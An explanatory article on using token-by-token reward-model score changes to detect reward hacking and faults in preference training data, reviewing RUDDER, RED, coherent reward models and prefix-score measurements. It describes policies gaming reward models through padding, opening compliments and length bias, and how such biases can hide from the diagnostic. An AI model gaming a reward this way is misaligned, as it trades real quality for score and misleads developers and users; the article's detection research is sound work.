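# Token-by-token reward scores as a check for reward hacking and training-data faults

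## Reward models and the score change at each token

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judgement because people are too slow and expensive to grade every response generated during training. The score covers the whole response. When it is wrong, developers cannot tell from the score alone which words caused the error or what went wrong in the reward model's own training.

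Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With little extra computation, a reward model can output a number after every token as well as after the last. Subtracting each number from the next splits the score into a sum of changes, one per token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, suggested in a single sentence that unexpected changes can reveal problems in training.

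### How preference pairs train a reward model

Reward models are trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person, or a language model with careful instructions, reads both and picks the better one. Developers then take an existing language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at a token into a single number, and adjust the network until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number.

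Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^w$ for the winning response, $y^l$ for the losing one, and $r(x,y)$ for the output at the last token of a complete response, the final score. The usual recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It takes the probability that the winner beats the loser to be $\sigma(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

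$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)$$

If the winner scores one point above the loser, the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning and the loss is 0.31. If the winner scores one point below, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it, and a score of 2.2 means little on its own. The loss also uses only the outputs at the last token of each response, so it doesn't directly constrain what the network outputs halfway through.

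### How the score trains a policy, and how that goes wrong

The policy is the language model that developers train to produce responses with high scores. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes well-scored responses more likely and badly scored ones less likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the goal as

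$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{ref}$ is a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

The formula accounts for the quality of a response only through the score. This allows reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through errors in the reward rather than through better responses. Suppose the people who compared responses slightly preferred ones that opened with a compliment, and the reward model learned this preference. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris." is enough, but "Great question! Paris." scores higher. With enough training, the policy will open with a compliment whatever the question.

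Wang and colleagues define the problem a little more strictly. Their "proxy gap" is the true quality of a response, which nobody observes directly, minus its score. They say reward hacking happens when training shifts the policy towards responses that score higher but are worse, so a harmless compliment would be a borderline case. Their survey lists padding, agreement with the user, inflated politeness and formatting tricks as the most common forms, and explains that these features are easier to produce than better reasoning. Score and quality tend to rise together early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is least reliable.

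### Four training faults

Misscoring means giving a response a higher or lower score than the intended standard would. It has many possible causes, four of which are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes.

Wrong labels are the simplest training-data fault. An annotator clicks the wrong button or believes a confidently stated falsehood, and the dataset then marks the worse response as preferred. Relabeling the pair fixes the error.

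A dataset can be skewed even when every label is correct, so checking labels one by one won't reveal the skew. For example, nearly all the good answers may be long, or the dataset may have thousands of questions about programming and only a few dozen about medicine.

A learned spurious feature is a fault in the network. The reward model gives higher scores for a property, such as the compliment, that is correlated with preferred responses in the training data but doesn't make them better. Skewed data often lead to this fault, but a network can also ignore a clear regularity in its data, so finding the skew does not prove that the network learned it.

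Pipeline errors are bugs, such as a script that swaps the winner and loser columns, cuts off long responses, or reads the score at the wrong token. These bugs can make the reward model useless even when the labels are flawless.

A check that shows only that something is wrong leaves a developer with all four possibilities, but one that also identifies particular words narrows the search, at least for faults tied to specific words.

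### Prefix scores and increments

Transformers used as reward models have a causal mask, which prevents the computation at each token from using later tokens. The output at the $k$-th token therefore depends only on the prompt and the response so far. This output is the prefix score, $r(x, y_{0..k})$, which is the score the reward model would give if the response ended there. One pass through the network computes the prefix scores at every token of the response.

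The increment is the prefix score at one token minus the prefix score at the token before it:

$$d_k = r(x, y_{0..k}) - r(x, y_{0..k-1})$$

The first token has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value. Nikulkov sets the score of an empty response to 0, which makes the first increment equal to the first prefix score. Now add up all the increments of a response whose last token is number $K$:

$$\big(r(x,y_0) - 0\big) + \big(r(x,y_{0..1}) - r(x,y_0)\big) + \dots + \big(r(x,y_{0..K}) - r(x,y_{0..K-1})\big) = r(x,y)$$

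When the score changes are summed, each prefix score except the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the final score remains.

Here is the compliment again with numbers. They are invented, and come from no actual reward model.

| Token | Prefix score | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| question | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ! | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Paris | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| . | 2.0 | -0.1 |
| end of response | 2.2 | 0.2 |

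The increments add up to the final score of 2.2. The flattering opening contributes 1.3 and the correct answer 0.8. If a compliment should not raise the score, the reward model may have learned a spurious feature, and the training pairs in which one response opens with praise are the place to look for the cause.

However, the shares depend on the starting value. Suppose this reward model outputs 0.3 after reading only the prompt. If we count from there, the first increment shrinks to 0.1 and the opening accounts for 1.0 of the total 1.9. The increments also add up to the right total whatever the intermediate scores are. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that those scores are meaningful, and in an ordinary reward model they may not be.

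### From RUDDER to RED

The idea of rewarding each step by the change in a prediction predates its use on language models. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) aimed to improve reinforcement learning with delayed rewards. One of their examples is an Atari bowling game in which the player gets points only at the end of an episode, long after the movements that steered the ball. A learning algorithm must work out which of hundreds of actions led to the points.

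The method first trains an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory, to predict the episode's total reward, or return, at every step. It then rewards each action with the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. If the bowler steers well and the predicted return jumps from 20 to 60 (illustrative figures), that movement immediately gets 40 points. If these rewards don't add up to the total the player received, a correction at the end makes up the difference.

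Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution of rewards optimal when the expected future reward is zero after every step. They prove that this holds exactly when the expected redistributed reward at each step equals the difference between two consecutive action values, where an action value is the expected return after taking a given action in a given situation. With perfect predictions, each action therefore gets credit for how much it changed the expected outcome. With imperfect predictions, a poor redistribution slows learning, but they also prove that the best policies stay the same as long as the redistributed rewards in every episode add up to the original reward.

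The method finished with a higher average score than its baseline on 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one on the other 23. Its clearest gains came in games with long delays.

An odd change in a prediction can simply be a prediction error, so it is not always evidence of a fault. The 2018 paper warns that if the true expected return does not change at some step, any credit at that step is a mistake, but a network whose predictions fluctuate will assign credit anyway. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that an LSTM suffers less from this than a network without memory, because its consecutive predictions share the same internal state and their errors tend to cancel. They still list spurious reward signals among the method's limitations.

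Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, carried the idea over to language models. In the standard set-up the policy receives a reward of zero at every token except the last, which gets the final score. They replace this with

$$\tilde{r}_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

where $R$ is the reward model and $y_{\le t}$ the response up to token $t$. This is the increment. Because they start from whatever the reward model outputs for the prompt alone, their increments add up to the final score minus that prompt-only score. The subtracted amount is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it does not alter which response is best.

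RED uses the reward model unchanged. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to individual actions, instead describes RED as training a small probe on the reward model's internal states to predict each token's contribution. Neither the equation above nor Li and colleagues' published pseudocode includes such a probe. Both apply the existing scoring layer at every token and subtract the previous token's score. RED therefore lacks the training that made these differences meaningful in RUDDER, whose network learned to predict the return at every step. An ordinary reward model learned to score only complete responses.

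### What RED found

Li and colleagues used the increments to train policies, not to look for faults. They trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and RLOO, one that compares several responses to the same prompt. The tasks were question answering, summarization, and balancing helpfulness against harmlessness.

The largest gain was in question answering with LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The policy's average score was 1.455 when trained using PPO with the usual single reward, and 3.475 with increments. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the policy to its starting point 33.5% of the time with the single reward and 59.5% with increments. Gains were smaller elsewhere. In summarization with the same model, the average score rose from 0.218 to 0.222. With the newer LLaMA3, the summarization score also rose, but GPT-4's preference rate fell from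 79.0% to 78.5%.

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with RLOO, combining a reward model for helpfulness with a second one for harm. Switching to per-token score increments raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%. The harm score improved in the PPO runs on the same dataset, so increments don't always make a model less safe. The RLOO result shows that a finer signal can help a policy raise one score at the expense of something else its developers care about.

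A test in the same paper suggests that a policy can make these gains even when the individual increments are badly wrong. Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward, as large as the normal spread of the increments within a response, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. PPO with the noisy rewards still beat PPO with a single reward at the end. This is good for training but not for diagnosis, because it means that a policy's improvement is little evidence that any one increment is right.

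Because nobody has an answer key for token rewards, 20 annotators each looked at ten responses with their increments and judged whether the rewards reflected the importance of the main words. They called 97% of the sequences reasonable. This was an easy test to pass, because the questionnaire allowed only "reasonable" or "not reasonable" and showed no other set of increments for comparison. It measures whether increments look plausible to a reader. Someone looking for training faults would want to know about the other 3%, and whether anything was actually wrong with the reward model there.

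### Nikulkov's suggestion

In an April 2026 paper, Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, takes the same difference but first trains a "coherent" reward model, in which each prefix score predicts the final score, much as RUDDER's network predicts the return. RED left out this training. The first of several benefits the paper lists for meaningful prefix scores is interpretability, since the differences between them, called increments, help to explain a final score and diagnose the model's behaviour. For example, a safety-focused reward model "should assign negative increments to unsafe content", and "unexpected increments can reveal training issues".

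Nikulkov does not specify which training issues the scores might reveal, and the four faults above would not all look alike. If a script had swapped the preferred and rejected responses throughout a safety dataset, the signs would probably be reversed nearly everywhere, with points added for instructions on making a weapon and subtracted for a refusal. A spurious feature should show up more locally, as points for a stock phrase. A few dozen wrong labels among tens of thousands of pairs might have no visible effect.

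To call an increment "unexpected", the person reading it also has to know beforehand how a sound reward model would change the score at that token. This is easy enough for a slur or a recipe for explosives, but much harder for the word "however".

Nikulkov presents this as a benefit of coherent prefix scores but does not test it. The paper's experiments cover accuracy on partial responses, errors in mathematical reasoning and the resources needed to train a policy. The paper lists using token-level rewards to correct safety violations among its future work. Nikulkov does not plant a fault in the training data in any of the experiments to see whether the increments expose it, or trace a strange increment back to a fault.

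## What a score change can and cannot mean

Increments carry information only if the prefix scores do, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that.

### Ordinary training leaves prefix scores free

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses can give a partial response any score. The loss uses only final scores, so changing the score after the third token, for example, does not change the loss. The proof treats each token's contribution to the score as an unknown in a set of equations. Training determines only the total of these contributions over the complete response, and infinitely many sets of contributions have the same total.

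Suppose three reward models agree on every complete response, and all of them give a certain four-token response a final score of 2. They could still have these prefix scores (the numbers are invented):

| Reward model | Prefix scores | Increments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 5, -3, 1, 2 | 5, -8, 4, 1 |

All three have the same training loss and rank every pair of responses the same way, so a policy trained on their final scores would learn the same thing from each. But a developer looking for faults would draw a different, unjustified conclusion from each: from A that only the last token matters, from B that the first token accounts for the whole score, and from C that something is badly wrong at the second token.

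The theorem is about what the loss allows. A real network might still produce sensible prefix scores as a side effect of training, because the same weights produce both the prefix scores and the final score.

Rashid and colleagues have some indirect evidence that they don't emerge reliably. They studied a method that adds prefix scores to a language model's own token probabilities, to steer its writing without retraining it. Prefix scores like A's would not steer the writing until the last token. They had a language model summarize 100 Reddit posts, always choosing the token with the best combined score, and graded the summaries with a separate reward model. Steering with an ordinary reward model gave an average grade of 1.57, and one also trained on partial responses gave 2.06. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the gap is suggestive but not large.

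### Making each prefix score a prediction

The reward model in that comparison was trained on truncated pairs. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses off after $i$ tokens, assume that the prefix of the preferred response is better than the other prefix, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the two. They take the label from the complete responses because, they acknowledge, people would struggle to compare half-finished answers and most datasets contain no such comparisons. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response starting with one prefix is preferred to a response starting with the other.

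Nikulkov's coherent reward model predicts the final score itself:

$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected final score given the text so far. It averages the final scores of all possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities form the continuation distribution, which depends on who or what writes the rest.

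Nikulkov would ideally predict the response's true quality, but nobody observes that, so the prediction target is the reward model's final score. This helps with finding faults because if the final score is too high for long answers, an accurate prediction of it will be too high as well, and the error will show up somewhere among the increments.

To train the prefix scores, Nikulkov adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. The "lookahead" term penalizes the squared distance between each prefix score and the final score:

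$$L_{LA} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r(x,y_{0..k}) - SG[r(x,y)]\big)^2$$

The "smoothness" term penalizes the squared distance between each prefix score and the next one:

$$L_{sm} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_{0..k-1}) - SG[r(x,y_{0..k})]\big)^2$$

$SG$ stands for stop-gradient. It makes the training algorithm treat the quantity in brackets as a fixed number, so each update moves the earlier score towards the later one, not the reverse. Both terms apply to the winner and the loser of each pair, with weights of 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for lookahead in the main experiments.

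Nikulkov says the lookahead term uses a stop-gradient because final scores lose accuracy faster without it. The paper's tables show the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 0.1, for example, final accuracy was 88.3% with the stop-gradient and 90.8% without it. Either the tables' labels are swapped or the explanation is wrong.

### What the two lemmas prove

Nikulkov's Lemma 1 is the standard fact that the expected value is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. If half the continuations of a prefix end with a score of 1 and half with a score of 3, the best prediction is 2. A prefix score that minimizes the lookahead term therefore equals the expected final score given the text so far, which is the property Nikulkov wants.

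Lemma 2 reaches the same result one token at a time, working backwards from the final score and making each prefix score the best prediction of the next. The score before the last token is then the expected final score. The score before that is the expected value of this expectation, which is again the expected final score, and the same holds for every prefix back to the start. A sequence in which every value is the expected value of the next is called a martingale.

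The backward order affects how increments can be read. Nikulkov shows that minimizing all the squared differences jointly would instead put each score halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. If the previous score were 0 and the expected next score 2, the current score would be 1 when it should be 2. Joint minimization would therefore spread a sudden change over several tokens and attribute part of a bad word's effect to the words around it. The stop-gradient in the smoothness term is meant to bring training closer to the backward procedure.

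Both lemmas describe an ideal predictor, and Nikulkov's own tests show that trained networks only approximate it.

### An increment is news about the final score

Suppose a response so far reads "The capital of Australia is", and the next word is "Canberra" with probability 90% or "Sydney" with probability 10%. Suppose also that the expected final score is 2 after "Canberra" and -1 after "Sydney". The prefix score before the name is then $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7$. "Canberra" changes the score by +0.3 and "Sydney" changes it by -2.7. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero.

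In a perfectly coherent model, the possible increments at every token average zero because the prefix score is already the average of the possible next scores. An increment measures how much a token changes the expected final score, not how good the token is. The correct answer, "Canberra", gets only 0.3 here because it was already likely, and it would get 0 if the writer always chose it. Nikulkov notes that the prefix score captures "expected final outcome after continuation, not intrinsic prefix quality".

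The first increment is an exception because it also includes the score expected from the prompt alone. RED starts counting from the reward model's output for the prompt. Doing the same here would remove the expected score only if that output were a good prediction of it, and neither of Nikulkov's two loss terms trains that output.

Researchers on mathematical reasoning use the same quantity, with the chance of a correct answer in place of a score. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, defines a token's increment as the chance of a correct answer after the token minus the chance before it, and calls tokens with a sharp change pivotal. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step of a solution by the same difference, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. A high prefix score can follow a bad step. In one of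 their examples, a solution whose latest step lowered its chance of success by 0.05 is still more likely to succeed than another whose latest step raised its chance by 0.20.

The most likely final answer can also change at a token that looks harmless. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, token by token. At each position they swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, had the model finish the text 30 times, and recorded the final answers. On a question about an actress, the most likely answer switched from correct to incorrect at the mistake itself, when the model wrote "Mia", the first name of the wrong actress. In an arithmetic problem, however, the most likely answer was \$3,528 or \$504 depending on whether the next token was an open parenthesis or the word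 "by".

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives similar cases from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In one, the solution begins "There are 4 friends". If a comma comes next, the model later leaves the host of the birthday party out of its count, but if "invited" comes next, it includes the host and gets the right answer. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't claim to have shown that the comma caused the error.

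If solutions with a comma at a certain point tend to be wrong, a coherent reward model that had learned from them should lower its score at the comma. A developer who saw a large drop in score there might suspect a spurious feature, although the reward model would be working as intended. The developer couldn't tell the two cases apart from the drop alone and would have to look at how responses with and without the comma usually end.

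### How a length bias can vanish from the increments

The dependence on likely continuations creates a problem for detecting reward hacking. The following example is derived from the definitions above, not from an experiment.

A response has answered the question and can stop or continue with a paragraph of padding. The final score is 1 if it stops and 2 if it continues. The padding adds nothing, so the reward model has a length bias of one point. If stopping and continuing are equally likely, the prefix score at the decision is 1.5. The score then rises by 0.5 if the response continues and falls by 0.5 if it stops, which makes the bias easy to see.

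If we now train a policy on this reward model until it always continues, every response will end with a score of 2. Refitting the prefix scores to these responses, without changing any final score, makes the prefix score at the decision 2 as well. Continuing then has an increment of 0, which does not show the bias, although the reward model would still give a padded answer one point more than a concise one.

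If $p$ is the probability of continuing, the prefix score is $1 + p$, the increment for continuing is $1 - p$, and the increment for stopping is $-p$:

| Chance of continuing | Prefix score | Increment if it continues | Increment if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | +0.9 | -0.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | +0.5 | -0.5 |
| 90% | 1.9 | +0.1 | -0.9 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 | -1.0 (never occurs) |

If the prefix scores are refitted as the policy changes, the increment on the exploit shrinks as the policy exploits the bias more thoroughly. A frozen reward model continues to show +0.5, because its prefix scores still reflect the original even split. Its increments then average above zero over what the policy writes, since the policy never takes the option worth -0.5. A developer could watch for a persistently positive average, which means that the policy's text scores higher than the old predictions implied.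 This doesn't prove reward hacking, because a policy that had learned to write better answers would produce the same pattern.

Continuing and stopping differ by one point in every row, so comparing them at the same place reveals the bias regardless of what the policy usually does. But this comparison needs only the final scores of a padded and an unpadded answer, which an ordinary reward model also provides. Increments can add a hint about where to cut the answer.

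### Who writes the rest

Nikulkov notes that the continuation distribution matches the training data when the reward model learns from a fixed dataset, but shifts as a policy trains. In Nikulkov's experiments, a frozen coherent model still gave the policy's training algorithm usable predictions of the final score. This result is reassuring for training, but it doesn't establish that the increments still point to the right words.

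How much a score changes also depends on the writer's ability. Setlur and colleagues measure the value of a step by having a model, which they call the prover, finish the solution with and without that step. A very strong prover solves the problem either way, so correct and incorrect steps both score about 0. The same happens with a very weak prover, because it fails either way. The most informative prover succeeds after the good step and fails after the bad one, and it may be weaker than the model whose steps it evaluates. Similarly, the score from a reward model fitted to a strong writer's responses might barely change after an arithmetic slip, because such a writer usually corrects it. An unchanged score is then weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

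Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, treat this dependence as a defect. In their example, the language model follows one opening with an ending worth 6 half the time and an ending worth -6 the other half, so the opening's expected score is 0. Another opening always leads to an ending worth 4, so it gets a higher prefix score, even though the best response begins with the first opening. If the training data had contained only the ending worth -6 for the first opening, that opening would have scored -6.

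They show that training on truncated pairs has the same weakness. Suppose a dataset contains three comparisons. In one, the best response beats a mediocre one. In the other two, the mediocre response beats poor responses that begin with the same words as the best response. This shared opening belongs to the winner in only one of the three comparisons, so it scores below the opening of the mediocre response. Its score depends on how often each ending appears in the data as well as on which ending people prefer.

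A drop in score can be hard to classify as a fault. Suppose most responses in a safety dataset that begin "First, mix the" go on to describe something dangerous. A cake recipe with the same opening will lose points at those words and regain them at "flour". The early drop is an accurate prediction for that dataset, but it also suggests that the dataset has too few recipes. Whether this counts as a training fault depends on what the reward model is for.

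Rashid and colleagues propose scoring a prefix by its best possible ending instead of its average one. They train each prefix's score towards the highest score available after one more token. The opening with endings worth 6 and -6 would then score 6, however rarely the good ending appears. In the length example, the score before the decision would be 2 for any policy, so continuing would leave it unchanged and stopping would lower it by 1. The bias would therefore remain visible as a penalty for stopping.

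This rule has drawbacks for diagnosis. Under ideal training, no token could raise the score after the start, because a token can only keep the best ending open or rule it out. Almost any bad passage can also be followed by a retraction and a good answer, so the score might hardly fall at the bad passage. And the highest-scoring ending may be one that nobody would write and that the reward model overrates. These objections follow from the definition, and the 2025 paper tests the method for generating text, not for finding faults.

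### Baselines for an unexpected increment

The simplest way to decide whether an increment is unexpected is to use a rule for a class of content, such as Nikulkov's rule that unsafe text should lose points. Such a rule is easy to explain and needs no second model, but it ignores that the score can drop before the unsafe text appears. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb and the response begins "Sure, here's how". If nearly all responses with that opening go on to give instructions, the score should drop at the opening. The instructions then add little new information, so their increments may be near zero. A script that checked only the instructions would report a fault in a sound reward model. Adding up the increments from the start of the response to the end of the unsafe passage would avoid this particular error.

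A reward model can also follow the rule and still be wrong, because the rule checks only the direction of a score change, not whether it is large enough. For example, an unsafe passage might lose 1 point while the neat formatting around it gains 3, and the response could then score higher than a refusal. Rules also exist only for the kinds of content that someone thought to cover.

Another baseline is the usual range of increments on responses believed to be sound, which at least gives a meaning to "large". *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of single tokens at which a mathematical solution goes wrong, argues for a statistical threshold because the absolute size of a drop in the chance of success is an unreliable guide. It estimates that chance by letting the model finish the solution many times from each token. With 30 attempts per token and a true chance of 50%, the difference between two neighbouring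 estimates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a drop of 10 points could easily be noise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) likewise treats the chance of success as a hidden quantity that a finite number of continuations can only estimate. A reward model outputs its prefix scores directly, without repeated sampling, but its predictions also have errors because it learned from data in which most prefixes have only one or a few endings.

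The usual range also differs by position. Nikulkov found that the score often jumps sharply at the end token, and explains that until then the response could still add something right or wrong, so an end token should be compared with other end tokens. Even then, a threshold that only 1% of normal increments exceed would flag about 5,000 tokens in 1,000 sound responses of 500 tokens each, and someone would have to read them or find a way to group them.

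More seriously, a fault that affects the reference responses becomes part of the usual range. If the reward model adds points for every bulleted list, a score gain at a bullet point falls within that range.

The choice of reference group can make this better or worse. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses models that score each step of a mathematical solution and may give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. Its method groups solutions by whether the final answer is correct and centres the step scores within each group, which removes the systematic bias in favour of wrong solutions. This is useful for training a policy, but a developer looking for faults would want to see the bias before subtracting it. Most open-ended questions also have no answer key for forming the groups.

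A second reward model can serve as a baseline without anyone having to define normal behaviour. The second model must be coherent too, because an ordinary model's prefix scores could be arbitrary. Two coherent models can still disagree for harmless reasons. In the length example, continuing scores +0.5 under a model fitted to an even split and 0 under a model fitted to a policy that always continues, although the two models' final scores are identical. Fitting both models' prefix scores to the same set of responses would remove that source of disagreement.

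Models trained on different preference data will often disagree about complete responses too. On test pairs from a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, Nikulkov's coherent model picked the preferred response 72.5% of the time when trained on that dataset, 62.6% when trained on the Skywork dataset, and 56.5% when trained on UltraFeedback. Nobody had planted a fault in any of them, so many of the differences between their increments would reflect different data and standards rather than errors. Training both models on similar data would reduce these differences, but then both may have learned to reward the same padding, and their increments for it would be similar.

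## Measurements of token-by-token scores

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain an ordinary reward model's scores on prefixes, so how well they predict the final score has to be measured. Several groups have measured this, hoping to save computing time in best-of-N sampling, a common method in which a language model writes many responses and only the highest-scoring one is kept. If scores on unfinished text predicted final scores, developers could drop weak candidates early.

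### Ordinary reward models on unfinished text

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, took 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and tracked the scores of Llama3-8B's responses sentence by sentence. They call the partial scores "chaotic". In a response about estimating a variance, the score fell by 6.13 points at a sentence ending "you can use the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 points two lines later, where the response began to define the symbols. Their figures add up to a score of 0.1 after the drop and 10.2 at the end. A rule that discarded low-scoring candidates would probably have discarded this response right after the drop.

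Qiu and colleagues suggest that the response introduced the formula too abruptly. Another possible explanation is that the reward model scores a prefix as if the response ended there, and a response that ends with a colon and no formula is useless. But the same reward model added 3.05 points at the word "Example:" in a response about Python, where the example was also still missing. A reader can easily think of a reason for almost any score change after seeing it.

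*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cut both responses in pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, to the same length and checked which one scored higher. Ordinary reward models scored the eventual winner higher in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, when guessing would give 50%. At every length, the same reward models agreed more than 65% of the time with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which judged the unfinished texts as they stood. The partial scores were therefore better at matching judgments of the unfinished text than at predicting which response would win.

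Two other groups report much better results. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), who are not the group that built RED, cut the text wherever the language model is unsure which token comes next. This uncertainty tends to be high at the start of a new idea, so the resulting segments are usually complete units of meaning. On HH-RLHF, scores at these cuts correlated strongly with the final score. They identified the preferred response more accurately than scores at fixed intervals, and almost as accurately as the final score. Li and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward model can approximate the expected final score, provided the prefix is semantically complete.

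Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, found high correlations between partial and final scores even when responses were cut at fixed lengths. They used 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, responses of up to 128 tokens, and a small reward model based on DeBERTa. The Pearson correlation was 0.51 after the first 32 tokens and 0.97 after 96. (A value of 1 means the two scores have an exact straight-line relationship, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.) Kendall's tau, which compares only the rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84.

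### How these results fit together

Much of the disagreement is about how much of the response remains to be generated. When 96 of at most 128 tokens have been generated, the partial and complete texts are nearly the same, so their scores should be close even if the reward model has learned nothing about prediction. Xie and colleagues looked at the first 50 tokens, where most of the response may still be missing. Li and colleagues found that the relationship between partial and complete scores became more linear as the prefix grew from a quarter to three quarters of the response.

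The reliability of a score also depends on where the response is cut off. Preference datasets contain complete responses, so a reward model is trained on many texts that end after a finished thought and few that end in the middle of one. Its score after a full sentence can be sensible even when its score three tokens earlier is noise.

The choice of prompts may explain another part of the difference. Some prompts lead to higher scores than others whatever the response, and the partial score reflects this from the first token. Pooling responses to many prompts therefore raises the correlation between partial and final scores. Qiu and colleagues tested the Cascade Reward Sampling cuts on many responses to a single prompt, about a third of the way through each response, and found "barely any correlation" with the final score. Cutting at complete units helped only slightly. One prompt is a small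 sample, but comparing responses to the same prompt is the right way to test whether the reward model reacts to the words of a response.

Changes between scores can be unreliable even when the scores are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.97, the error in predicting the final score is about a quarter as large as the spread of the final scores. If the final scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the error has a standard deviation of about 1 point, which could easily exceed the effect of a single word.

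Li and colleagues found that ordinary reward models give longer prefixes higher scores on average. In a coherent reward model, the average prefix score should be the same at every position, because the scores at every position predict the same final scores. A small increase in an ordinary reward model's score may therefore mean only that the text got longer.

The changes in an ordinary reward model's score are therefore usable at best from sentence to sentence, and mainly late in a response. Nikulkov tests whether training can make the scores usable at every token.

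### Nikulkov's training runs

Nikulkov used Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, and kept 10% for testing. The reward models started from six sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Llama 3.1 8B. Nikulkov trained each model in up to four ways on the same pairs: with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, with the two coherence terms added, and with each of two rival methods, ImplicitPRM and TC-λ.

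ImplicitPRM derives token scores from the probabilities that a pair of language models assign to each token. TC-λ, which is closer to Nikulkov's own method, trains each prefix score towards a blend of later scores, with nearer scores counting for more. Its inventors applied it to text classification, and Nikulkov adapted it to preference pairs.

The main test is whether a reward model can pick the preferred response after reading only the first half of each one:

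| Starting model | Ordinary | ImplicitPRM | TC-λ | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.0% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 77.8% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 78.3% | not given | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 84.7% |

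Coherence training raised the largest model's accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9%, but the 1.7B model's only from 52.3% to 57.6%. On complete responses, accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary model's at every size. At 32B, for instance, it was 93.5% without the coherence terms and 93.6% with them.

ImplicitPRM did best on half-finished responses at three of the six Qwen sizes, but it lost accuracy on complete ones. At 32B it picked the right complete response only 82.6% of the time. A developer who wants to diagnose an existing reward model would have to replace it with a noticeably worse one. TC-λ kept its accuracy on complete responses but trailed the coherent model on half-finished ones at every size. This may be because Nikulkov's setting for the blend reduces a score's weight by 5% for each token of distance. A score 100 tokens ahead then counts for less than 1% as much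 as the next one, so the scores for early prefixes of long responses are trained mostly on nearby scores.

The benefit of coherence training doesn't grow steadily with model size. The 1.7B model did worse than the 0.6B model, and the 8B model did worse than the 4B. The result rose from 74.3% at 8B to 88.7% at 14B, but the two largest models also used batches half as large and so received twice as many updates. Nikulkov reports a single run for each model, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern is due to size.

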